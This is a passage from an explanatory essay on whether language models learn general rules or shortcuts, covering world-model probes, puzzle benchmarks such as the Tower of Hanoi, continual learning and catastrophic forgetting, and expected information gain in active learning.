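Pretraining also helped. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict at each point in a game whether black or white had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without pretraining. Models that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on new tasks like this one. This suggests that the models had learned partial information about the board that carries over to some new tasks.

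Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The instructions said that a planet was orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had learned from large amounts of text about physics, so a lack of information about gravity is unlikely to explain the failure. Still, the test covered only five systems, and the full probe was too expensive to run.

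### Objections to the orbit experiment

The orbit model was small, with less than 1/600 of Chinchilla's parameters, and it was trained only on positions. It did not need to calculate forces to fit that data. A model also trained on data about collisions, tides and spacecraft might have benefited more from learning a general law.

Vafa and colleagues also relied mainly on fine-tuning with a small set of examples to adapt their models, and the size of that set affects the results. With 10 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's score for respecting state rose to 0.86, but its score for distinguishing states fell to 0.36. With 500 examples, the two scores were 0.58 and 0.85. The two scores were never both close to 1, but they varied enough with the number of examples that no single pair describes a fixed property of the model.

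To check some other explanations, the researchers repeated the orbit experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and made the test easier by giving the model the correct answers for part of each test orbit. The results were still poor, and in the recovered formula the force still shrank exponentially with distance instead of in inverse proportion to its square.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) raises a more specific objection, tracing the failure partly to the 7,000 bands used for each coordinate. A transformer starts with unrelated random numbers for each token, so at first its representations of two neighbouring bands are no more alike than those of two bands at opposite ends of the solar system. It has to learn from the data which bands are close together, and Liu and colleagues found that the original model had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate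 map of space, the model could not have calculated distances accurately, let alone forces that depend on them.

They measured the effect in a simpler problem with a single coordinate. If $R^2$ is the quality of the map, where 1 is perfect, the remaining error followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bands. Doubling the number of bands multiplied the error by about 2.5, and it took about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. Making the model's internal representation larger hardly helped beyond a certain point. In this case, a choice about how to present the data mattered more than the size of the model.

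Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the positions during training, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. Its predictions became more accurate, but it still did not represent Newton's law well. When it could use the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the previous two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

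So the same type of network can learn something like Kepler's method or something like Newton's, depending on how much of the past it can use. This weakens any general claim that transformers cannot learn physical laws. But the model with the longer history predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less well.

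This reply has limits, too. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, every sun had the same gravitational strength, so two positions were enough to calculate the next one. In the original data, the suns' masses varied, so a model would need more of the orbit to estimate them. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which show that the model's internal numbers contain the force, but not that the model would use it on a new task.

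Kepler's ellipses fit the orbit of every planet in the simulation and fail only in situations that the training data leave out, such as a planet with a second star nearby. Whether a regularity counts as a general rule or a shortcut depends partly on the situations in which someone wants to use it.

### How training can produce a shortcut

Next-token training can teach a model a shortcut that fails even when the test problems are just like the training problems. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with a path-finding task that looks easy. The task is like finding a route from a town square, where several roads lead outwards and never meet again. The model receives a shuffled list of road segments, each given as a pair of places, and a destination at the end of one road. It has to list the places on the way there.

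Only the first step is difficult. To choose the right road, the model has to trace the route back from the destination or look ahead along every road. After that, each place leads to only one next place, which the model can find by looking up its current place in the list.

During training, the model predicts each place after receiving the correct earlier ones, so it soon learns the look-up method, which works for every step except the first. Predicting the later places would otherwise require the model to learn how the whole route fits together. With the look-up method, only the first step still requires planning, and in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, training on that step was not enough for the models to learn to plan. They ended up choosing the first road at random.

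With five roads of ten places each, such a model finds the destination 20 percent of the time. Its prediction error still looks low. The error is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, for the first place and almost zero for the other nine, so the average is about 0.23 bits per place. That average corresponds to a typical probability of 85 percent for the correct next place.

The models learned the task when they had to list the route backwards, because each place on the way back from the destination has only one predecessor. The failure therefore came from the order of the predictions and the help the model received during training, and does not show that transformers cannot represent the solution. A model that can write notes before it answers could also trace the route backwards first. The experiment mainly demonstrates that a lower average error can remove the incentive to learn the harder part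 of a task.

At each token, a standard transformer uses the same internal numbers to predict the next token and to store information for later predictions. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) split these two jobs into separate streams of calculation. Their largest model, with about 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 66.3 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 63.2 percent for a standard model trained on the same text. Control experiments indicated that extra memory or computation explained only part of the gain. The results suggest that having to predict the next token can interfere with keeping track of a situation, though they don't show that standard models learn shortcuts.

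### Familiar problems in altered form

Outsiders usually cannot examine a commercial language model's internal calculations or training data, but they can change a problem so that a general method still works and a memorised answer does not. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned questions from a well-known set of school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed.

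They also added irrelevant remarks to the questions, which lowered scores by up to 65 percent. For example, a question about how many kiwis someone had picked might mention that five of them were small, and some models subtracted the five. A pupil might make the same mistake, since school questions seldom include irrelevant numbers, so the result alone does not prove that a model has no concept of subtraction. It does show that these models, which are now old, relied partly on the usual form of such questions.

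Several of the same researchers at Apple later became dissatisfied with mathematics tests in general. They noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 one. One possible reason was that the older questions had entered the training data. The researchers therefore switched to puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules.

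### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty, and a simulator checked every move.

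On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size every model's success rate fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, though they had plenty of space left. When Shojaee and colleagues included a step-by-step method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions, the models still failed at about the same number of discs.

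Marcus considered this strong support for his view. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he concluded that even the latest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", where "beyond the distribution" means on problems unlike those in their training data.

 

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, yet the scoring counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, nearly all the answers were correct, although he ran only a few trials.

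The first of these criticisms is sound, but it affects only the larger River Crossing puzzles. The token limit is a weaker explanation for the failures. A model with 64,000 tokens could list the moves for 12 discs, by Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, but most models failed before reaching 9. The short program is also one of the most common exercises in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it from memory.

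A better reply starts with how errors compound over long tasks. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $T$ moves without a mistake is $p^T$.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
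| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

A model that applies the right rule with a small, constant risk of error at each step would therefore also seem to collapse as the number of discs rises. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models a rule for which disc to move at each step. At step 12, for instance, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds the last 1 in the third place from the right, and moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves, but it followed the curve that accumulating small errors would produce.

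This accounts well for the effect of length, but not for everything Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves of a puzzle that needs only 11. The researchers suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit Marcus's argument about familiarity. But the puzzle also has more complicated rules, and nobody outside the companies can check how often it appeared in the training data.

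Later studies have repeated the basic result. The Decoder reported that a Spanish research group largely confirmed Apple's observations but interpreted them differently. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine types of puzzle. Accuracy again fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50 percent, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

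Utsho and colleagues expected a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, so they interpreted the sharp fall as a sign of pattern matching. But the formula their paper gives for the Tower of Hanoi, $p^T$, produces a sharp fall even if the model's method stays the same. They also found that gains on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others. This is better evidence for Marcus, because accumulating errors would not explain it. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so it cannot show whether the newest models have the same limits.

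Longer reasoning greatly improves results on some puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles at different levels of reasoning effort, and the model solved 81 times as many at the highest level as with no reasoning. But the best models in the study solved only 27.0 percent when asked directly. At GPT-5.2's highest level, 35 percent of requests failed for technical reasons before the model returned an answer, so its score partly reflects the reliability of the service.

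Marcus is right that success on short, familiar puzzles did not guarantee success on longer or rarer ones. The collapse alone does not show that the models lacked a rule, because a system can have the right rule and still apply it unreliably. But whether a model lacks the rule or applies it unreliably may not matter much to someone who needs 1,000 correct steps in a row.

### Problems without a known answer

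Open mathematical problems avoid the main weakness of ordinary benchmarks, because a model cannot recall a solution that nobody has found, but this holds only if the problems really are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers, which was useful but not a discovery.

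*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an earlier and clearer case. Its system, FunSearch, looks for large "cap sets", which are sets of points on a grid with three possible values in each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. A language model wrote programs to build such sets, a separate program checked and scored the results, and the best programs went back to the language model as examples to improve on. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

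The new set cannot have come from memory. The language model may still have relied on programming techniques and mathematical ideas from its training data, but human mathematicians also build on known methods. A more serious difficulty is that FunSearch made a great many attempts and used an automatic checker to discard the bad ones. If each attempt had a one in 100,000 chance of success, a million independent attempts would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of producing at least one success. The whole system made the discovery, so the result shows little about how often the language model alone would be right.

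To judge what such a success shows about general ability, researchers would need to know how many problems the developers tried, how many attempts each took and how much help people gave. They could also change a condition of the solved problem and see whether the system can adapt its method. A system that had learned a general principle should need far fewer attempts to solve the changed problem.

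When a reliable checker is available, this kind of search needs only one success among many attempts, but a long puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi requires every move to be correct. The same model could therefore contribute to new mathematics and still be unable to follow a simple rule for 1,000 steps.

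## How models learn after training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it, so a model that keeps making mistakes in a 1,000-step puzzle can't practise and do better the next day, as a person can. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Unless the developer trains the model again, any later improvement has to come from the text it receives.

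*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built from workplace assignments, covers the possibilities with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) .$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the model's weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ for the notes and other records that the harness keeps, $e_n$ for new experience and $U_n$ for the procedure for learning from it. Systems in everyday use mostly change $s$ and leave $\theta$ unchanged. A model can also learn from its input within a session, without any lasting change.

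| Where the learning happens | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | Instructions, examples, corrections | Only the calculations for this input | Until the session ends or the input is full | Very long inputs, misleading examples |
| Stored notes and records | Summaries, saved lessons, documents | Files outside the model | Until a person or program deletes them | Missing details, outdated or irrelevant notes |
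| Weights | Training examples or rewards | The model itself | Until later training overwrites it | Loss of earlier skills, cost |

### Learning from the current input

Pretraining can teach a model to adapt, even though it only trains the model to predict text. Suppose the training data contain thousands of lists of house prices, each from a different town. In one town every extra square metre adds 2,000 euros to the price, and in another it adds 5,000. No single figure stored in the weights would be right for all the lists, so to predict the later lines of each list well, the model has to work out the figure from the earlier ones. Training therefore favours weights that carry out this calculation, which also works for a town that was not in the data.

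Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw an early sign of this around the time of GPT-2. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression on numbers that were new to it.

In a smaller example of the calculation, a hidden rule labels numbers "yes" or "no", and the model has to predict the label of 9. At first, four rules for "yes" are equally likely: the number is even, greater than 10, a multiple of 4, or a multiple of 3.

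| New example | Rules that still fit | Probability of "yes" for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 25% |
| 12: yes | all four | 25% |
| 10: no | greater than 10, multiple of 4, multiple of 3 | 33% |
| 8: no | greater than 10, multiple of 3 | 50% |
| 17: no | multiple of 3 | 100% |

The loss on a correct "yes" has fallen from 2 bits to zero without any change to the weights. The result still depends on the model's inductive bias, since "multiple of 6" also fits all four examples and gives "no" for 9. A real model doesn't keep such a list of rules, but training to reduce log loss pushes its predictions towards those in the table.

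One account of the mechanism is based on the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Attention layers let the calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens, so they could compare 9 with the labelled numbers. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and researchers often link them to knowledge stored during training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found that useful information in the training input shifted the pressure to change from the feed-forward layers to the attention layers. By intervening in the models' calculations, they confirmed that this shift made the answers depend more on the input. This supports the idea that in-context learning relies heavily on attention, but it doesn't identify the procedure that attention carries out.

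The same researchers tested how models respond to examples that contradict their training. They trained small models on simple rules, such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and varied the number of worked examples in each input. They then gave the models examples of a different rule, in which 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. On this task, models trained with more examples per input relied more on the new examples and less on the rule they had learned in training. On a last-digit arithmetic task, the number of examples made no difference.

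Uzunoglu and colleagues call this reliance "context addiction". The name is fair if the examples are mistaken, but a user teaching the model a new rule needs it to rely on the examples, so the experiment also shows in-context learning working as intended.

In a larger experiment, they trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only how much text the model could use at once. Scores on tests of knowledge and language understanding were highest at about 2,048 tokens and then declined. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens. Their explanation is that a model learns to store fewer facts in its weights when it can find them earlier in the same book. The test questions were short, which may partly explain why the best length was so low, and the models were tiny by current standards. Still, the result suggests that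 longer inputs do not always improve a model.

### Notes and retrieved records

A harness can save information from one session and add it to the model's input in a later one. It can also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, in which a man who cannot form new memories tattoos clues on his body. The model still has to learn from the notes in context each time, and the notes do not make it any better at using the information.

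They also lose details. Patel has described how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, undid an improvement that he and the system had worked out together, after the harness replaced the session with a summary that left out the reason for the change. A model can also use its notes too readily. According to *When Memories Get Good*, the model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up irrelevant saved notes, although newer models are better at ignoring them.

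*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems gain from experience. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and some column names are obscure. A system that works this out early needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

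They ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start for every problem. If the average scores are $r_1$ with experience and $r_0$ without it, and the maximum is $r_{\max}$, the gain is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0} .$$

A hypothetical system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. The best real system also achieved about 25 percent of its possible gain.

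| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the input | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes written by the model | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the input | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Automatic retrieval of memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes written by the model | 7.8% | $14.30 |
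| GPT-5.4 | A "playbook" updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for notes and playbooks, but automatic retrieval did just as well with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error for those two results are 6 and 9 percentage points. Each task has only tens of problems, so much of the history fits into the input, which favours keeping all of it.

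Systems often kept an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In a task on disease outbreaks, experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to learn, but no system found it.

*Continual Learning Exam* used longer assignments. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a system reviews bug fixes for a computer chip and later adapts and tests them and documents them for customers. The harness keeps notes from task to task, while the model's weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt.

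These scores are weak evidence about learning because they also depend on skill and reliability. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the work must meet every one, so small errors add up as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A system that met each criterion 98 percent of the time would pass 58 percent of such assignments. The results are close to those of a system with a constant 75 percent chance of passing each assignment it attempted, which would complete 24 percent of tasks and pass 46 percent of all assignments. But later assignments are harder, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning.

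### Why new training erases old skills

Changing the weights would let a model keep what it has learned without rereading it. But training on something new can make a model lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers described it in small neural networks in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show how this happens. Suppose the old task requires $a = 1$, with an error of $(a-1)^2$, and the new task requires $a + b = 3$, with an error of $(a+b-3)^2$. After learning the old task, the model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

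1. Its error on the new task is 4. Raising $a$ slightly would reduce the error just as much as raising $b$.
2. Training therefore raises both weights at the same rate, until $a = 2$ and $b = 1$.
3. The error on the new task is now 0, but the error on the old task has risen from 0 to 1.

The weights $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ would have solved both tasks. Training missed them because it reduces the error on the new task without protecting the old one, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains. In a large model, each weight contributes to many skills, so training on a new task can disrupt many old skills at once.

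Freezing all the weights would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) write that the field still lacks a theoretical understanding of when and why continual learning fails, and they propose a theory for one class of networks.

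IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the usual remedies into three groups. In the example with two weights, each of them can find the solution that training missed:

- **Replay** mixes old examples into the new training, so raising $a$ now increases part of the error.
- **Regularization** penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, would protect $a$ and leave $b$ free to change.
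- **Added capacity** keeps the old weights fixed and trains new ones. This is like freezing $a$ and training only $b$.

Replay takes a lot of computing power when there is a lot to preserve. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to add capacity, trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a few recipes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

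In 2026, MIT researchers proposed Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student writes its own answers, and training brings them closer to the teacher's reasoning instead of making the model copy someone else's answers. These answers are already close to what the model would normally write, so the weights may need to change less. According to Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention*, the method gave higher accuracy than conventional fine-tuning and preserved more earlier knowledge, but needed more computation.

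Google has tried to build models whose parts learn at different speeds. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, extends this idea to several parts that update at different rates. IBM reports that Hope, a prototype built this way, predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on common-sense tests. It also beat several other designs at finding a single fact in a long text.

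Those results concern prediction and recall, which are different from keeping an old skill while learning a new one. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that they do not solve the problem of forgetting. The lack of continual learning in commercial models is also partly a choice. Goodhart says companies might keep weights fixed even if forgetting were solved, because customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work the same way today. Transformer points out that a model that learned from every user could also learn racism from malicious ones.

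### Is this a major obstacle?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play from them. He thinks users are in the same position when they write instructions for language models. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions improve after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement is lost when the session ends.

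Patel estimated that if AI made no further progress, it would replace fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Sutskever agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a serious problem.

In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference between models and people is one of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also suspected that some ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's editing tasks, and that companies had not made this easy to use. If he is right, Patel's experience reflects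 the limits of the available products more than the limits of the technology.

Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By October 2026 no public evidence clearly showed that this had happened. *Continual Learning Exam*, published that month, describes leading systems such as Claude Cowork and Codex as following predefined procedures for memory and skills, with some freedom to choose what to keep. Patel's December 2025 forecast has held up better so far. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Douglas's forecast is hard to score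 because "satisfying" could mean a useful memory feature or a model that learns as an employee does.

### Can long inputs replace new weights?

Optimists also argue that models may not need to change their weights to learn a job. They reason that employees often take six months to become productive, so a model that could keep six months of experience in its input could learn the job there. Patel describes this argument, then disagrees with it, in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

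Someone who reads, hears or says 200 words a minute for six hours a day gets through about 9 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens, in 125 working days. Several models can now take 1 to 2 million tokens at once, so the text alone would require an input six to twelve times as long. Images and video would add much more. Amodei says that models already adapt very well within a million tokens, and that only the cost of running them prevents longer inputs.

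*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that long inputs, good retrieval and better management of notes might be enough for any practical purpose, even if people learn differently, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel replies that a record that grows with every user and every day is impractical. People compress their experience when they learn, and he thinks this helps them apply it to new situations. He adds that serving users reveals what people need and where models fail, but the model learns nothing from it.

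The experiments give each side some support. Keeping the full history was the best method, or tied for best, for the models in the table from *Continual Learning Bench*, so long inputs compete well with other kinds of memory. But even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, on tasks far shorter than six months of work. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights, so their results do not show whether one would do better.

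### A world larger than the model

Sutton has a more fundamental objection to fixed models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating the approximation. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

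A model with a fixed number of weights has limited room for detail, and the details that matter most depend on what it is working on. A pocket map has a similar limit. It can show only one district in detail, so a traveller needs a different map on reaching the next district, even if no street has changed. If the hypothesis is right, more pretraining would reduce a model's need for updates but never remove it.

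This is a strong argument for continual learning but a weaker one for changing the weights, because a model with fixed weights could look up a new "map" in its notes. Sutton and Javed would also need to show that stored text cannot hold what an agent has to learn, which is more plausible for learning to play the saxophone than for learning a company's accounting rules.

Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a figure that is his judgment rather than a test result. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units in a network so that the network can keep learning. The resets help maintain this ability, known as plasticity, but a cure for forgetting also has to preserve what the network already knows.

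### How much data models and people need

Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 146 million words in 20 years. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 7,000 times as many. In his 2026 essay, Patel says that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but he doesn't explain how he got that figure. Any such comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight, sound and touch, and a language model learns about far more subjects than any one person.

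Amodei accepts that the difference is real and calls it a puzzle. He suggests that pretraining lies between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts with random weights while evolution has already given the brain much of its structure. In-context learning would then lie between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, an employee's learning should be compared with how quickly a trained model learns within a session, where a few examples can be enough.

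In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt guesses that a human brain performs the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much. If these figures are even roughly right, a method that learned as efficiently as people do, with a similar amount of computation, could produce far more capable systems on existing computers. The shortage would then be in learning methods or data.

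In the interview, Patel asked Amodei why companies build practice environments for particular programs, such as Slack, if models can already learn quickly within a session. Amodei answered that the aim is to train models on enough different tasks for their skills to generalise. He compared this to the step from GPT-1, which learned mostly from fiction and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages.

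Patel doubts that this will be enough for jobs that allow few attempts. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem and compare the results, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept placing test orders. He thinks this is one reason models have been slower to master ordinary computer use than coding. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but they cannot build a realistic copy of an election campaign or a new business. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same events thousands of times to find out which decision made the difference.

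## How a learner chooses what to observe next

A learner that gets only a few attempts has to choose them well. A language model makes no such choice in pretraining, because its developers select the text before training starts. Before an active learner asks a question or runs an experiment, it needs to estimate how much it is likely to learn from the result. The standard estimate is expected information gain, the amount by which the learner expects the result to reduce its uncertainty.

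### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a learner gives each hypothesis $h$ the probability $p(h)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_h p(h) \log_2 p(h) .$$

This is the log loss the learner can expect when it finds out which hypothesis is true. With eight equally likely hypotheses, it is 3 bits. Suppose a question $q$ has several possible answers $o$, and each answer would leave an entropy of $H_o$. The expected information gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

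$$\text{EIG}(q) = H - \sum_o p(o \mid q)\, H_o .$$

For example, a plumber knows that one of eight sections of a water pipe is leaking, and can test any group of sections at once. Testing a single section finds the leak one time in eight. Otherwise seven sections remain, with an entropy of about 2.81 bits, so the expected gain is $3 - \frac{7}{8} \times 2.81 \approx 0.54$ bits. Testing four sections together always leaves four, with an entropy of 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. Halving the remaining sections with each test always finds the leak in three tests, while testing one section at a time takes 4.4 tests on average.

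When answers are partly random, another form of the same quantity is easier to use:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(o \mid q) - \sum_h p(h)\, H(o \mid h, q) .$$

Expected information gain is the unpredictability of the answer minus the part that would remain even for someone who knew how the answer was produced. The result of tossing a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it would remain, so a learner gains no information from watching. A learner that always chose to observe whatever it predicted worst could watch coin tosses forever.

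Starting with a question that has a lower immediate gain can sometimes reduce the average number of questions needed. Suppose the plumber has a fixed list of tests, and one of them splits the pipe into two groups of four sections. This gains 1 bit, but if the other tests can only rule out one section at a time within those groups, the plumber needs 3.25 tests on average. Another test splits the pipe into groups of five and three, which gains 0.95 bits. If the remaining tests can divide those groups almost evenly, the average falls to 3.125.

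Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, compared language models with the best possible plan in a version of twenty questions. The model had to identify a hidden item in a table by asking about one attribute at a time. Some tables listed 25 or 100 animals, cars or places with yes-or-no attributes, and others listed up to 300 artificial items with attributes such as colour and material. For each set $C$ of remaining candidates, the researchers calculated the lowest possible average number of further questions:

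$$\text{Cost}(C) = \min_q \left( 1 + \sum_o \frac{|C_o|}{|C|}\, \text{Cost}(C_o) \right) .$$

Here $C_o$ is the set of candidates that would remain after answer $o$, and the cost is zero once a single candidate is left. The seven models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steadily narrowed down the candidates but used more questions than the best plan required. The models had no tools or scratchpad, so some of the extra questions may have come from errors in tracking the candidates.

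Questions also cost time and money. Dutta and colleagues show that, if the aim is to reduce uncertainty at a reasonable price, another question is worth asking when

$$\text{EIG}(q) > \lambda\, c(q),$$

where $c(q)$ is its cost and $\lambda$ is the number of bits that one unit of cost has to buy. But some bits are more useful than others. In another of their experiments, a system had to write product descriptions without knowing which tone, length and format the customer wanted. An automatic check covered the length and format but ignored the tone. A rule that gave priority to questions about format and length, and asked at most two, raised the pass rate from 4.2 to 37.5 percent and roughly doubled the number of tokens. In this experiment a formula written by the researchers chose the questions, and the language model only wrote the descriptions.

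### Why intervening beats watching

Some questions can't be answered from the data, however much there is. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors gave a treatment to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) |
| Mild cases | 19 of 20 recovered (95%) | 72 of 80 recovered (90%) |
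| All patients | 59 of 100 recovered (59%) | 78 of 100 recovered (78%) |

The treatment helped in both groups, but treated patients recovered less often overall because most of them were severely ill before treatment. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

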